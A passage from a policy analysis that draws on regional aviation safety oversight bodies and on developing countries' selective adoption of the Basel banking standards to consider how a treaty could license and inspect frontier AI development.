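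In AI licensing, pooling would probably work best for inspecting data centres, because several neighbours might each have a few sites. It would help less with model testing, because a shared testing team would have as little to do as a national one if no member state had a frontier developer. Such a group would do better to buy tests from a country that performs them regularly.

### From advice to certificates

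ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS) Concept of Operations* (2018), a plan for assessing oversight bodies, distinguishes three levels of work that a state can delegate. The plan assumes that a state's law already allows delegation and leaves each state to confirm this. The legal changes in the table are therefore inferred from the powers each level involves.

| Level | Work of the regional body | What the national regulator keeps | Likely change in national law |
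|---|---|---|---|
| 1: advice and coordination | Advises regulators and coordinates their work | Every inspection and decision | Little or none |
| 2: operational assistance | Trains staff, drafts model rules, helps with inspections and certification | The final approval, and staff able to review the body's reports | A right for outside inspectors to enter premises and see records |
| 3: certification | Issues certificates or regulations, or runs full accident investigations | The duty to make sure the body does the work properly | Legal force for the body's decisions, with rules on appeals, suspension and penalties |

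These levels are broad. ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025) lists fifteen regional bodies and the functions each reports. SASO, the southern African organization, reports some operational assistance because it provides training, prepares members for audits and drafts model regulations. AAMAC, a body of French-, Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking African states, reports operational assistance because it works on certifying and monitoring ASECNA, an agency that runs air traffic services for many of its members. Training a regulator's staff requires much less trust than inspecting a company on the regulator's behalf, yet both count as Level 2.

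The founding agreement also has to specify whose rules the shared inspectors apply. If the members keep different national regulations, an inspector must learn each set, and pooling saves much less. ICAO advises states to decide at the start whether to harmonize their separate laws or adopt common ones. An AI treaty with shared minimum criteria would remove some of this difficulty, though some parties would probably add stricter rules.

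Under an AI treaty, a regional body limited to advice could explain the licensing criteria to national officials. A body that also gave operational assistance could test a model and send the results to the national regulator, which would grant or refuse the licence. A body with certification powers would grant the licence itself and could withdraw it. National law would have to make the withdrawal binding on the company. Otherwise, the company could continue training while disputing who had the authority to stop it.

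### Who stays responsible

A state that delegates work to a regional safety oversight organization (RSOO) remains responsible for that work under the Chicago Convention, so ICAO expects each RSOO member to keep enough capacity to monitor what the organization does on its behalf.

This rule limits how far pooling can go. A government cannot close its aviation authority and pay a regional office instead, because it would have nobody to notice if the office stopped inspecting. The rule is also hardest on the states that need the most help. A regulator with no airworthiness engineer may join an RSOO to borrow one, but be unable to judge the engineer's report.

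Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention goes further and allows one state to transfer responsibility to another. ICAO's assembly adopted it in 1980, and it entered into force in 1997. It addresses a problem created by aircraft leasing. Suppose an airline based in Kenya leases an aircraft registered in Ireland. Ireland would normally be responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness certificate, its radio and crew licences, and its compliance with the rules of the air, even if the aircraft never flew to Ireland. Under Article 83 bis, the two governments can agree that Kenya will take over some or all of these duties. Ireland is then no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred.

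The transfer binds another country only if that country has ratified the article and has been told of the agreement through ICAO's public register or directly by one of the two governments. This protects other countries from a dispute in which each government says the other was in charge. The article applies only to aircraft that an operator from another state uses under a lease, charter or similar arrangement. It does not let a state transfer its responsibilities to an RSOO.

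Under Article 64 of the EU's 2018 aviation safety regulation, a member state can ask the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to take over certification, oversight and enforcement. Once the agency accepts, the state is no longer responsible for those tasks under EU law, but it still owes countries outside the EU its duties under the Chicago Convention.

An AI treaty could borrow from Article 83 bis to cover developers that are based in one country and train their models in another. If the country with the data centre had inspectors but no model testers, it could transfer the review of the training plan to the developer's home state and continue to inspect the site itself. Article 83 bis sets no minimum audit score for the state that receives the duties, so an AI treaty would need to add a test of competence to prevent a government from transferring a licence review to a partner that was no better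 at it.

### Four bodies with very different powers

The table compares EASA with three smaller organizations: the East African Community's Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (CASSOA), the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) and the Central American Agency for Aeronautical Safety (ACSA).

| | EASA | CASSOA | PASO | ACSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 31 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Operating since | 2002 | 2007 | 2007 | 2000 |
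| Legal basis | EU regulation | Protocol to a regional treaty | Its own treaty | Resolution of its parent body |
| Sources of money | Fees and charges, EU subsidy, payments by non-EU countries, earmarked funds | Member contributions, foreign and voluntary funding | Member contributions, user fees, foreign funding, a World Bank project | Parent body's income, member contributions, voluntary sources |
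| Work it reports doing | All three levels | Advice | Advice and some operational assistance | Operational assistance |

These entries come from ICAO, which does not publish staff numbers or budgets alongside them or show how members' audit scores changed after they joined. The entry for CASSOA uses 2021 data, so the agency may do more today. The bodies also reported their own levels. In the 2024 edition of *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms*, ICAO instead gave its own judgement of what each body did, and warned that this could differ from what the body reported. The switch to self-reporting makes the current list less reliable as evidence of capacity.

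EASA is the most powerful of the four, mainly because its members already shared a legislature. European regulators formed its predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities, through an agreement signed in Cyprus in 1990, as a cooperative body without legal powers. In 2002 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU replaced that arrangement with a regulation. EASA now drafts common rules, which the European Commission adopts and which apply across the Union. But ICAO's manual describes most licensing and certification as work for national authorities, with EASA issuing approvals only in clearly defined cases. Funding through fees also suits Europe better than most regions, because it has large manufacturers that need certificates and can pay for them.

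CASSOA shows that an agency can have a strong legal foundation and still play a limited role. The East African Community created it through a protocol to its existing treaty, and it began work within two months of the signing in 2007. It has its own legal personality, so it can accept delegated functions, collect fees and negotiate with lenders in its own name. Yet in the 2021 data, it reported only advisory work.

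PASO took much longer to set up. Pacific ministers decided to create it in 1998, the treaty opened for signature in 2004, and it entered into force in 2005 after five of the ten members had ratified it. The organization still depends partly on foreign money. In 2025 it adopted a common set of policies, procedures and inspection tools based on New Zealand's aviation rules, and began a pilot. PASO (2025) expects the new framework to provide shared inspectors and common training and reduce duplicated work. New Zealand isn't a member, so the islands are in effect using a richer neighbour's rules without having to persuade it to join. PASO had existed for eighteen years when it introduced these shared procedures, and it is too early to know whether they will work.

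ACSA has the most unusual funding, because part of it comes from the operating income of its parent, COCESNA. COCESNA provides air navigation services in Central America, so ACSA's income grows with air traffic and does not rely wholly on six finance ministries. ACSA also opened quickly, nine months after COCESNA's council decided to create it.

The same arrangement creates a conflict of interest. ACSA depends on an air navigation service provider for money and administration, yet it reports air navigation services as one of its areas of work. In its manual, ICAO tells states to separate safety oversight from both service provision and accident investigation, and ACSA lists accident investigation among its areas too. A pooled AI regulator funded by a regional cloud company might have a secure income, but it would have a similar conflict because its inspectors would be examining their funder's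 data centres.

### Dues, powers and overlapping memberships

In March 2017, ICAO and EASA held a forum in Ezulwini, Eswatini (then Swaziland), on the future of regional safety oversight organizations (RSOOs), of which there were then seventeen. The 200 participants came from 48 states and 32 international organizations. ICAO's *Proposed Global Strategy and Action Plan* (2017) records that the forum considered the RSOOs' greatest challenges to be sustainable funding and adequate powers for their work. Ministers from thirteen African states attended, and the ministerial meeting called for a strategic plan to strengthen the African RSOOs.

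The complaints changed little over the following years. In 2018 ICAO wrote that difficulties kept some RSOOs from delivering the expected results, citing its evaluation from the previous November. In 2022 ICAO again reported shortages of money and staff and missing legal frameworks. The announcement for ICAO's *3rd RSOO RAIO Forum*, a global forum in Guyana in September 2026, lists long-term viability on the agenda.

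Nearly all fifteen bodies on ICAO's list rely at least partly on member contributions. A government under pressure can easily postpone its payment, since the RSOO is unlikely to withdraw safety help over one missed instalment. The other members then have to pay more or accept less inspection. ICAO's 2017 and 2022 papers do not give the amounts members owe, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortage comes from unpaid dues rather than from budgets that were too small from the start.

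ICAO has suggested a charge on air passengers as a steadier source of funding, with strict rules on transparency. The West African Economic and Monetary Union planned to fund its regional agency partly through user fees and a passenger safety charge. ICAO listed the scheme as not yet operational in August 2025, and the union's commission has been contributing funds since 2012. Some RSOOs also earn their own income. The Banjul Accord Group's organization, BAGASOO, whose seven West African members include Nigeria and Ghana, sells training and software. This income helps, but an organization that depends on training fees has a reason to assign its best inspectors to teaching instead of inspections.

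The West African union's agency also shows how slowly states hand over powers. The union's heads of state founded it by a legal act in October 2013. Nearly twelve years later it had not started work, and a smaller regional unit was operating in its place. That unit issues regulations, which is a function at the certification level. Only two of the fifteen bodies, EASA and the Interstate Aviation Committee of former Soviet states, report without qualification that they work at all three levels.

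ICAO's papers do not explain this reluctance state by state. A government that gives up certification loses the fees and the ability to be lenient with a national airline. It may also object, with better reason, that the Chicago Convention would still hold it responsible for certificates it did not issue. An AI treaty could weaken that objection by transferring responsibility along with the power, as Article 83 bis does between states.

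Many states belong to more than one of these organizations. All seventeen members of AAMAC also belong to at least one other organization on ICAO's list. The Comoros belongs to three. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are in both CASSOA and SASO, so each has to deal with two sets of meetings, two budgets and potentially two sets of model regulations.

Overlap between regional bodies can be sensible when they divide the subjects between them. AAMAC's agreements with the two other francophone organizations limit it to air navigation, while the others handle matters such as airlines and crew licences. AAMAC's member states use the same provider of air traffic services, so it makes sense for one body to supervise it. By the same reasoning, states that host a cloud company's data centres might share an inspectorate even if they belonged to different trade blocs.

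Staffing is the other persistent weakness. Airlines recruit inspectors from regional bodies as well as national ones, and an RSOO that borrows inspectors from its members' regulators loses them when they leave those regulators. There seem to be no public figures on how many inspectors RSOOs have lost this way. AI companies could disrupt a regional body even more, because a shared testing team might have only a handful of people and one company could hire them all.

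### What became of the Global Aviation Safety Oversight System

The Eswatini forum also supported the Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS), a plan to make delegation safer. States seeking outside help had no independent way to know which organizations were competent. Under GASOS, ICAO would assess oversight bodies, recognize the competent ones and publish a directory of what each could do. The directory could include national regulators willing to work for other states, so a country would not have to depend on its own region.

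Under the original design, ICAO would match each function to the questions it already used in its audits of states, and a body seeking recognition for issuing certificates would first have to undergo a similar audit activity. A state that delegated work to a recognized body would then face a narrower audit, as ICAO proposed in 2018. This would have reduced the duplicate inspections that burden small regulators and given governments a reason to choose a competent provider.

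ICAO narrowed the scheme over time. According to ICAO's *Implementation Support*, the version its Council approved in 2019 for regional oversight organizations (RSOOs) and regional accident investigators (RAIOs) covered advice and operational assistance but not certification. ICAO ran pilot assessments of ACSA, BAGASOO and PASO before the pandemic, which delayed the follow-up. By 2023 it had replaced recognition with a score. It renamed the scheme the RSOO and RAIO Assessment Programme in 2024, and its assembly formally narrowed the scope in 2025.

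Taking part is voluntary, and the organization pays ICAO's costs. According to ICAO, the organization applies, assesses itself against ICAO's questions, hosts a visiting team and then draws up a plan to correct any faults. ICAO issues the score once the organization has sufficiently addressed the findings and other ICAO staff have reviewed the report.

Few bodies have been assessed. ICAO completed the first assessment under the revised programme in October 2024, when it examined CASSOA's general organization and its work on airworthiness. ICAO's newsletter of July 2026 reported positive feedback from CASSOA but did not give the score. AAMAC was due for an assessment by the end of 2026, and PASO had discussed one for 2027 at its annual meeting. ICAO also planned to simplify its fees to make it easier for other bodies to apply.

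The move from recognition to a score shifts the difficult judgement from ICAO to the regulator. Recognition would have meant that ICAO considered a provider fit for a particular job. With a score, even a weak regulator has to decide for itself whether, say, 74 percent is good enough. ICAO has not said in these papers why it made the change. Liability is one possible reason, since a government might blame ICAO if a recognized provider missed a dangerous fault. The law article *Global Aviation Safety Oversight System* treats liability as one of the issues the scheme raised.

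Most states under an AI treaty could not judge a model tester's competence themselves, so a directory of competent testers would be useful to them. Judging by GASOS, the directory would probably remain short if testers had to volunteer and pay to be assessed. The treaty could instead require that delegated tests come only from assessed organizations, and fund the assessments from its common budget.

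### Whether pooling raised standards

ICAO's manual reports a strong correlation between how well states oversee safety and their accident rates. That supports the case for better oversight, but it doesn't show that regional safety oversight organizations (RSOOs) provide it. Richer countries tend to have better-paid inspectors, newer aircraft and better airports, so they would probably have fewer accidents with or without an RSOO.

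Europe is the clearest case of this difficulty. Its region scored above the world average on every critical element in 2024, but countries such as France and Germany had experienced regulators and large aviation industries long before EASA existed. EASA has probably helped most by giving manufacturers and airlines one set of rules, and by supporting smaller members that could not have written such rules or certified a new airliner alone. Malta and Luxembourg would therefore be better evidence for pooling than France, although they too are rich and EU membership changed much else about them.

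The results from Western and Central Africa are more informative. Three RSOOs there have 21 member states between them, and AAMAC covers many of the same countries. As the audit scores showed, the region matches Europe on written regulations but is far behind on resolving safety problems. This is what we would expect if regional bodies mostly supplied model rules and training and left enforcement to national regulators. It doesn't prove that they did, because ICAO and foreign donors also helped states write regulations, and the region might have lagged on enforcement for many other reasons.

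Membership has not been enough to satisfy outside assessors. In ICAO's 2021 data, Kyrgyzstan was a member of the Interstate Aviation Committee, which reported work at all three levels, but the EU still banned every Kyrgyz airline at the time. Belonging to a body with wide powers evidently did not mean that the body had fixed the national regulator or could replace it. Angola belongs to SASO, and most of its airlines also remain banned.

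ICAO's *Survey to gather insight into the functions and impact* (2025) sought direct evidence by asking governments about the quality and effect of the services they received from regional bodies. Responses were due by 18 September. ICAO promised to keep the answers anonymous and to analyse only the combined results. Anonymity may have encouraged honest criticism, but it also prevents outsiders from using the survey to learn which states a particular RSOO has helped. ICAO's July 2026 newsletter reported on the assessment programme but gave no survey results. Opinions would also be weaker evidence than inspection records, because a regulator that depends on an RSOO for free training has a reason to praise it.

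ICAO could better estimate the effect of an RSOO by using scores it already has. ASSA-AC, the Central African organization, works on aircraft operations, airworthiness, crew licensing and airports, but not on accident investigation. Suppose its members' scores had risen by an average of 12 points in those four subjects since they joined, and by 7 in accident investigation. Growing national wealth would probably have helped both, so the five-point difference would be a better estimate of the RSOO's effect than the full 12. The estimate would still be too high if governments had chosen to pool the subjects they were already planning to reform.

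## How developing countries adopted the Basel banking rules

The Basel standards are rules on bank capital, liquidity and supervision that regulators from the main financial centres have written since 1988. Every party to the Chicago Convention must meet ICAO's standards or notify ICAO of any difference, but most of the world's bank regulators have no such duty towards the Basel standards. Many adopted them anyway, including some rules they lacked the staff to supervise. Their experience can therefore show which parts of a demanding standard a weak regulator adopts when it can choose, and what happens when it adopts too much.

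### Who writes the rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consists of 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. Its members agree to apply its standards in full to their internationally active banks, according to the World Bank's *Standards in Finance*, part of its *World Development Report 2025*. Countries outside the committee may adopt as much or as little of the standards as they like. The committee wrote the standards for large banks that operate across borders, and many of these countries have no such bank of their own.

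The first version, Basel I, dates from 1988 and set a minimum for banks' capital. Capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Basel II followed in 2004 and let some banks measure risk with their own models. Basel III, which the committee agreed in stages after the 2008 financial crisis, required better capital and added rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice. Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, put Basel I at 30 pages, Basel II at more than 300 and Basel III at more than 600.

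The Basel Committee also publishes principles on the powers, independence and methods that a bank supervisor needs. Its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) calls them universally applicable. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against them, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators, but countries can decline an assessment.

### The capital behind one loan

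Under Basel I, a supervisor could check the capital for a loan with one line of arithmetic:

capital = loan × risk weight × 8 percent

The risk weight was 0, 20, 50 or 100 percent, depending on the type of asset. Every commercial loan had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank that lent $1 million to a company needed $80,000 of capital. A $1 million asset in the 50 percent category required $40,000. The supervisor had to confirm that the bank had put the loan in the right category and that the capital existed.

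The four risk categories were crude. Suppose a bank could lend $1 million to an established exporter at 5 percent interest or to a shaky new company at 12 percent. Both loans required $80,000 in capital, so the rule gave the bank no reason to choose the safer borrower.

Basel II offered two ways to calculate how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Under the simpler standardised approach, supervisors or credit rating agencies supply the risk weights. Under the other, the bank uses its own model to estimate how likely the borrower is to default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula then uses these estimates to calculate the capital the bank needs to survive all but the worst year in a thousand.

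Suppose the same $1 million loan has two and a half years to run, and the bank would lose 45 percent of it in a default. If the bank estimates the chance of default at 1 percent, the Basel II formula for company loans requires about $74,000 of capital. If it estimates the chance at 0.5 percent, the formula requires about $56,000. Lowering the estimate by half a percentage point cuts the required capital by about a quarter.

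A supervisor would struggle to prove that the lower estimate was wrong. Among 1,000 similar loans, a 1 percent chance of default means about ten defaults a year, and a 0.5 percent chance means about five. If eight borrowers default, either estimate could be right. The supervisor would need records from many years, including a recession, and a small country may not have 1,000 comparable loans.

To check a model, the supervisor has to find out whether the bank's data include bad years, whether the bank records defaults consistently and whether its earlier predictions came true. Supervisors commonly compare a bank's ratings with those of outside agencies, but Jones and Zeitz point out that many developing countries have no national rating agency and that the global agencies rate only the largest companies there. In the less advanced version of the model approach, the supervisor also has to supply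 some of the figures, including the share of a loan that a bank loses in a default.

A supervisor also needs a credible ability to withdraw permission for an inadequate model, as Andrew Bailey, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in 2014 in remarks cited by Jones and Zeitz. That takes protection from lawsuits and a willingness to confront well-connected bankers. Banks usually have better data and more specialists than their supervisors, and in richer countries they have used this advantage to tune their models in their own favour.

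AI licensing would share the problems of both Basel methods, fixed risk weights and banks' own risk models. A computing threshold resembles a fixed risk weight because an official can check it from the number of chips and the hours they ran. But two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in capability, just as two loans with the same weight can differ in risk. A developer's own safety tests resemble a bank's risk model. Most of the evaluation rules that Schwab and colleagues found let the company test itself, so a regulator would have to judge whether those tests could have detected a danger.

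### Four components out of ten

Jones and Zeitz take their figures from Financial Stability Institute surveys of 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. The institute is part of the Bank for International Settlements and helps bank supervisors apply the standards. Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and counted a component as adopted once the regulator had published a final rule.

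By 2015, 71 of the 100 jurisdictions had adopted at least one of Basel II's ten components, but the average jurisdiction had adopted only 3.52. Fifteen had adopted eight or more. For Basel III, 41 jurisdictions had adopted at least one of its eight components, and the average was 1.34.

Regulators mostly avoided the parts that were hardest to supervise. Only 19 jurisdictions let banks use their own models for any kind of risk, and that number had not grown since 2010. Of the 41 that had started on Basel III, 34 had adopted its new definition of capital, but only 16 had adopted the countercyclical buffer, which requires the supervisor to recognise a credit boom while it is happening.

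Even these modest figures may be too high, because regulators answered the survey voluntarily and those with something to report were probably more likely to reply. No outside party systematically checked the answers, though a spot check of national laws found them generally accurate. Jones and Zeitz counted published rules, so their figures don't show whether banks obeyed them.

A series of regressions examined why some countries adopted more components than others. Each one estimated how the number of components varied with one feature of a country, holding constant the size of its financial sector, measured as private credit relative to GDP. The Basel II regressions used 115 countries in 2008, and the Basel III regressions used the 100 from 2015.

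| Difference between countries | Extra Basel II components | Extra Basel III components |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit higher by 39 percent of GDP | About 2 | 0.31 |
| At least one domestic bank operating abroad | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Regulatory quality higher by one standard deviation | About 1 | No clear difference |
| Larger share of the market held by foreign banks | No clear difference | No clear difference |
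| Banks already holding more capital | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| More supervisors per bank | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The result for supervisors is surprising, since a shortage of them is supposed to be a main obstacle. Jones and Zeitz doubt the data. China reported 16,546 banking supervisors and New Zealand reported seven, so countries probably counted different things. The broader measure of regulatory quality did predict adoption of Basel II, as well as which countries allowed banks to use their own models. These are correlations in a small sample, and wealth may explain part of them, because rich countries tend to have large financial sectors, good regulators and banks abroad.

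The result for capital is easier to interpret. Countries with thinly capitalised banks did not adopt less, so the cost to banks was probably not the main obstacle. Jones and Zeitz instead blame the complexity of the standards and the work of adapting them to local conditions. In a survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, supervisors from emerging and developing countries said their most important constraint was the shortage of skilled people.

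Some components also had little to regulate, such as the rules on derivatives risk in countries where banks hardly trade derivatives. Governments that direct banks to lend to favoured industries had a further reason to hold back from adopting the standards, which assume that supervisors act independently and markets set the price of credit.

### Adoption since 2015

*The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, May 2018) is the newest broad survey of countries outside the Basel Committee. It sorts countries by the version of the capital rules they mainly used.

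| Region | Using Basel III | Using Basel II | Using Basel I | Countries surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Middle East | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Asia | 8 | 3 | 7 | 18 |
| Africa | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6 | 1 | 16 | 23 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Many of the 60 countries that used Basel III were in Europe, where 23 of the 33 countries follow EU law. In the other four regions, 29 countries used Basel III and 29 still used Basel I. A country counted as using Basel III if it had adopted the new definition of capital, the minimum ratios and at least two of Basel II's methods for measuring risk, even if it had not adopted the rest.

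The two surveys are hard to compare overall, partly because the later one included fewer countries from Africa and Latin America. Adoption of individual rules gives a better idea of the change. The number of jurisdictions with Basel III's main liquidity rule rose from 21 in 2015 to 54 in 2018. The number with Basel III's leverage ratio, a much simpler rule that sets capital as a share of total assets, rose only from 13 to 16, so complexity evidently does not explain every choice of which rules to adopt.

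In the World Bank's 2016 survey of 134 countries, 84 percent of high-income countries used Basel III. No low-income countries did, and almost two-thirds of them still used Basel I.

The countries that write the rules have been slow as well. The final parts of Basel III were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee reported that by the end of September 2026, banks in only 47 percent of member jurisdictions were applying all of them. The members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, so a lack of trained supervisors can hardly explain all of the delay. A licensing treaty would need realistic deadlines for its strongest parties too.

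### Why regulators adopted more than they could supervise

Many regulators that were short of staff still went beyond Basel I, for reasons that had little to do with the risks in their own banks. Ethiopia stayed with Basel I, which Jones and Zeitz attribute partly to limited money and personnel.

Developing countries adopted the Basel rules partly to attract investors. An investor in London can read a country's banking rules online but cannot watch its examiners at work, so publishing the latest standard is an easy way to look well regulated. *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (te Velde, 2019) summarises an Oxford-led research project on ten countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union. The project found that politicians promoted Basel II and III to show that they welcomed foreign investment, sometimes in the hope of building a financial hub.

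Countries also adopted the Basel standards to help their banks expand abroad. Before a foreign bank opens a branch, the host regulator has to decide whether the bank's home regulator is adequate, usually by checking it against the Basel standards. If it isn't, the host can require the bank to set up a separate local company with its own capital, which costs much more than a branch. South Korea and Taiwan adopted Basel I in the 1990s to secure access to foreign markets. In 2015 an executive director of India's central bank warned that any departure from global standards would hurt Indian banks abroad.

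Advice from the IMF and the World Bank encouraged some countries to adopt the rules, as did the example of neighbouring regulators. But the Oxford project found that international institutions and global banks applied less direct pressure than earlier writers had assumed. Regulators also had their own reasons to adopt the rules, since officials who followed international practice were easier to defend after a bank failed. In China, supervisors could also use the Basel rules to argue for more independence from local politicians.

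The regressions offer some support for the argument about expansion. Countries with at least one domestic bank operating abroad adopted more components, while the share of the home market held by foreign banks made no clear difference. Most parties to an AI licensing treaty would have no frontier developer selling abroad. If the same pattern held, they would lack the strongest commercial motive to adopt its rules, unless trade restrictions like those Trager and colleagues proposed gave them another.

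None of these motives requires good supervision, because the investor, the host regulator and the adviser can see that a rule exists long before they can tell whether anyone enforces it.

### Kenya and Nigeria

Poor countries were the least likely to use the newer standards. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* reports how many of the 22 components of Basel II, its later amendments and Basel III were in place in 45 low-income and lower-middle-income countries in 2015. Nineteen countries had adopted none, 21 had adopted between one and nine, and five had adopted between ten and thirteen. Of the eleven cases in the Oxford project, only Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan had adopted any components by 2015.

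Kenya's regulator led the country's adoption of the Basel rules, taking up the simpler parts and leaving the more advanced ones. Te Velde groups Kenya with Bolivia and Tanzania as countries where regulators, rather than politicians or international institutions, drove selective adoption. Developing-country regulators who adopted the rules selectively took account of their own technical capacity. Fewer than a fifth of countries outside the Basel Committee adopted the rules that rely on banks' own models.

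In the loan example, the standardised approach gives a company without a credit rating a risk weight very close to the Basel I figure, so the bank still needs about $80,000 of capital for a $1 million loan. A supervisor can check that in a minute and spend more time on questions that matter more in a small banking system, such as whether the borrower is repaying or is a relative of the bank's chairman. The regulator also does not need a team of statisticians to examine models that only a few large banks could build.

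When a regulator leaves out the more complex rules, a careful bank with good records gets no reduction in required capital for lending to safer companies, so it has less reason to improve how it measures risk. Choosing which rules to adopt also takes expertise, because a regulator has to understand a rule fairly well before it can decide to leave it out. Jones and Zeitz cite a World Bank finding that some small or poor countries did not think through the options and adopted rules too complex for their banks.

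Te Velde classes three countries, Nigeria, Angola and Vietnam, as cases of "mock compliance", where a country formally adopts rules that change little in practice. Nigerian banks championed Basel adoption at home because it helped them expand abroad, which plausibly explains how rules can end up existing mainly on paper. Once the central bank publishes a rule, a bank applying for a foreign licence can point to it. Enforcement comes later, requires staff and money from the regulator, and might reveal that a large bank is short of capital.

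*Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a page from Making Finance Work for Africa, describes Nigeria more favorably. It says Nigeria decided to implement only the parts of Basel III that its supervisors considered well suited to the country, which sounds much like Kenya's approach. Both descriptions can be true, since a regulator may choose sensible rules and then fail to enforce them. The label alone is weak evidence, because te Velde does not say which Nigerian rules went unenforced or at which banks. A survey based on published rules also could not show whether Nigeria enforced them.

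Unenforced rules can do more harm than no rules, because outsiders rely on the figures banks report under them. For example, a bank that reports $120 million of capital and $1 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12 percent, above the minimum of 8. If $60 million of its loans are worthless and no examiner has made the bank write them off, its real ratio is about 6.4 percent. A foreign regulator that trusted the published 12 percent would let the bank expand.

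A licensing treaty could produce the same false comfort. A government could copy the treaty's testing requirement into law, accept each developer's report without reading it closely, and issue a licence that other parties would then have to recognise.

### Proportionality, sequencing and their critics

The usual remedy is proportionality, fitting a standard's demands to the size and risk of the regulated firms and to the regulator's resources. Nearly all jurisdictions already do this; Hohl and colleagues found that 97 of the 100 they studied modified the capital rules in some way.

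A regulator can adapt Basel III to its banks in three ways. It can divide the banks into classes and apply the standard only to the largest. It can apply the whole standard to every bank but exempt some from a particular rule, such as exempting banks that trade very little from the capital charge for trading losses. Or it can write one modified set of rules for the whole banking system, which makes sense where all the banks do much the same simple business.

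In a 2019 joint statement with its consultative group, which includes non-members, the Basel Committee said that countries outside it may use rules "broadly consistent" with the principles of its standards. It also said it does not expect even internationally active banks to use their own models, so a developing country can disallow them without falling short of the standard.

In a survey of 90 jurisdictions by the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, regulators said banks were harder to compare when they followed different rules. Regulators also found it hard to decide which banks should get simpler treatment and to keep banks from restructuring to qualify. For example, if lighter rules apply below $1 billion of assets, a bank may stop growing at $990 million or split in two. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run just short of the computing threshold.

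A deeper objection is that applying rules proportionately takes skill. The World Bank makes this point about anti-money-laundering rules, which let banks do simpler identity checks on low-risk customers. Countries with weak regulators underuse these exceptions, although their people often have the most to gain from easier access to a bank account. An official who cannot judge the risk will tend to apply the full rule to be safe.

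This is one reason to specify the order of reforms instead of letting each regulator choose it. Several experts cited by Jones and Zeitz argue that a country should strengthen supervision before it lets banks use their own models. Of the 19 jurisdictions that allowed models in 2015, all but Bahrain and Peru had also adopted Basel II's component on supervision. The Basel Committee's consultative group proposed that small economies with little cross-border banking introduce the main liquidity rule gradually.

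The IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* implies a sequence of this kind. The Core Principles apply everywhere and cover basics such as legal powers, independence and the ability to intervene early. They do not generally require Basel III, but since the 2024 revision they have required a leverage ratio. A country with few supervisors could therefore start with a sound legal basis and one simple capital rule, then add the more complicated parts of Basel III when its banks need them.

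The revision also made the baseline harder to meet. The committee turned several optional criteria into essential ones and added demands on cyber security, climate-related risks and the soundness of banks' business models, with no transition period. The IMF expects many countries to need time to comply and more of them to ask for technical help. It insists that proportionality should not dilute the standards, but a supervisor with ten examiners now has more essential criteria to meet.

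The Global Economic Governance Programme, writing before the latest revision, found surprisingly little empirical evidence that complying with the Core Principles makes banking systems more stable. Strong supervision is a plausible place to start because every other rule depends on it, but the evidence for any particular order of reforms is weak.

Other proposals put part of the burden on the rule-makers. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, set up a task force on Basel III in developing economies. It concluded that these countries adopt the standards because they consider it in their long-term interest, even though the standards bring them new risks. It addressed its recommendations to both international and local policymakers. te Velde wants poorer countries to have a greater say while the Basel Committee is still drafting. If states without AI developers helped draft a licensing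 treaty, they could point out criteria that a small regulator could not check.

### Whether simpler rules are weaker

Banks and politicians sometimes regard simple rules as inferior, and some are. Basel I, for example, gave all commercial loans the same risk weight, which rewarded banks for choosing risky borrowers. But the record since then does not show that more complex rules are stricter.

Basel II was far more complex than Basel I, and it reduced the capital that some of the largest banks had to hold by close to 30 percent, mainly by letting them use their own models. Jones and Zeitz attribute this to those banks' influence over the negotiations.

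Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and its model produces an average risk weight of 20 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are $200 million, so the 8 percent rule requires $16 million of capital. The leverage ratio requires 3 percent of total assets, or $30 million, regardless of the model. Leaving aside differences in what counts as capital, the leverage ratio is stricter whenever the average risk weight is below 37.5 percent, since 8 percent of 37.5 is 3.

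Many countries that let banks use their own models to calculate capital requirements have no simple rule to limit the damage if supervisors miss a mistake. Hohl and colleagues found 15 Basel III countries outside Europe that allowed such models. Six had adopted the leverage ratio, and none of the 15 had the separate floor that European countries used to limit how far models could reduce capital. The other nine had therefore adopted the most demanding part of the standard without either safeguard.

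Developing countries often combine simple methods with high minimum capital ratios. Of the 29 Basel III countries outside Europe, 15 set minimum ratios above the Basel level, compared with three of the 31 in Europe. According to Making Finance Work for Africa, the central bank of the West African monetary union set a ratio about 3.5 percentage points above the standard.

A high required ratio is effective only if banks keep honest accounts and the regulator is willing and able to act on them. A 2009 study cited by Jones and Zeitz found that the banking commission in francophone West Africa lacked the power to enforce corrections. Unless that has changed, the region's strict ratio may be less demanding in practice than a lower one elsewhere. A simple rule makes breaches easier to detect, but the regulator must still be able to punish them.

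For AI, a simple and strict rule might forbid a training run above the computing threshold unless a recognised foreign laboratory had approved the plan and inspectors had confirmed that the site was secure. A small regulator could enforce that. The rule would sometimes block a harmless project, much as a flat risk weight makes a bank hold too much capital against a loan to a safe borrower, and it would miss dangerous models that needed little computing. A small regulator probably couldn't correct these errors case by case.

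### When the rule is a treaty duty and the firms are foreign

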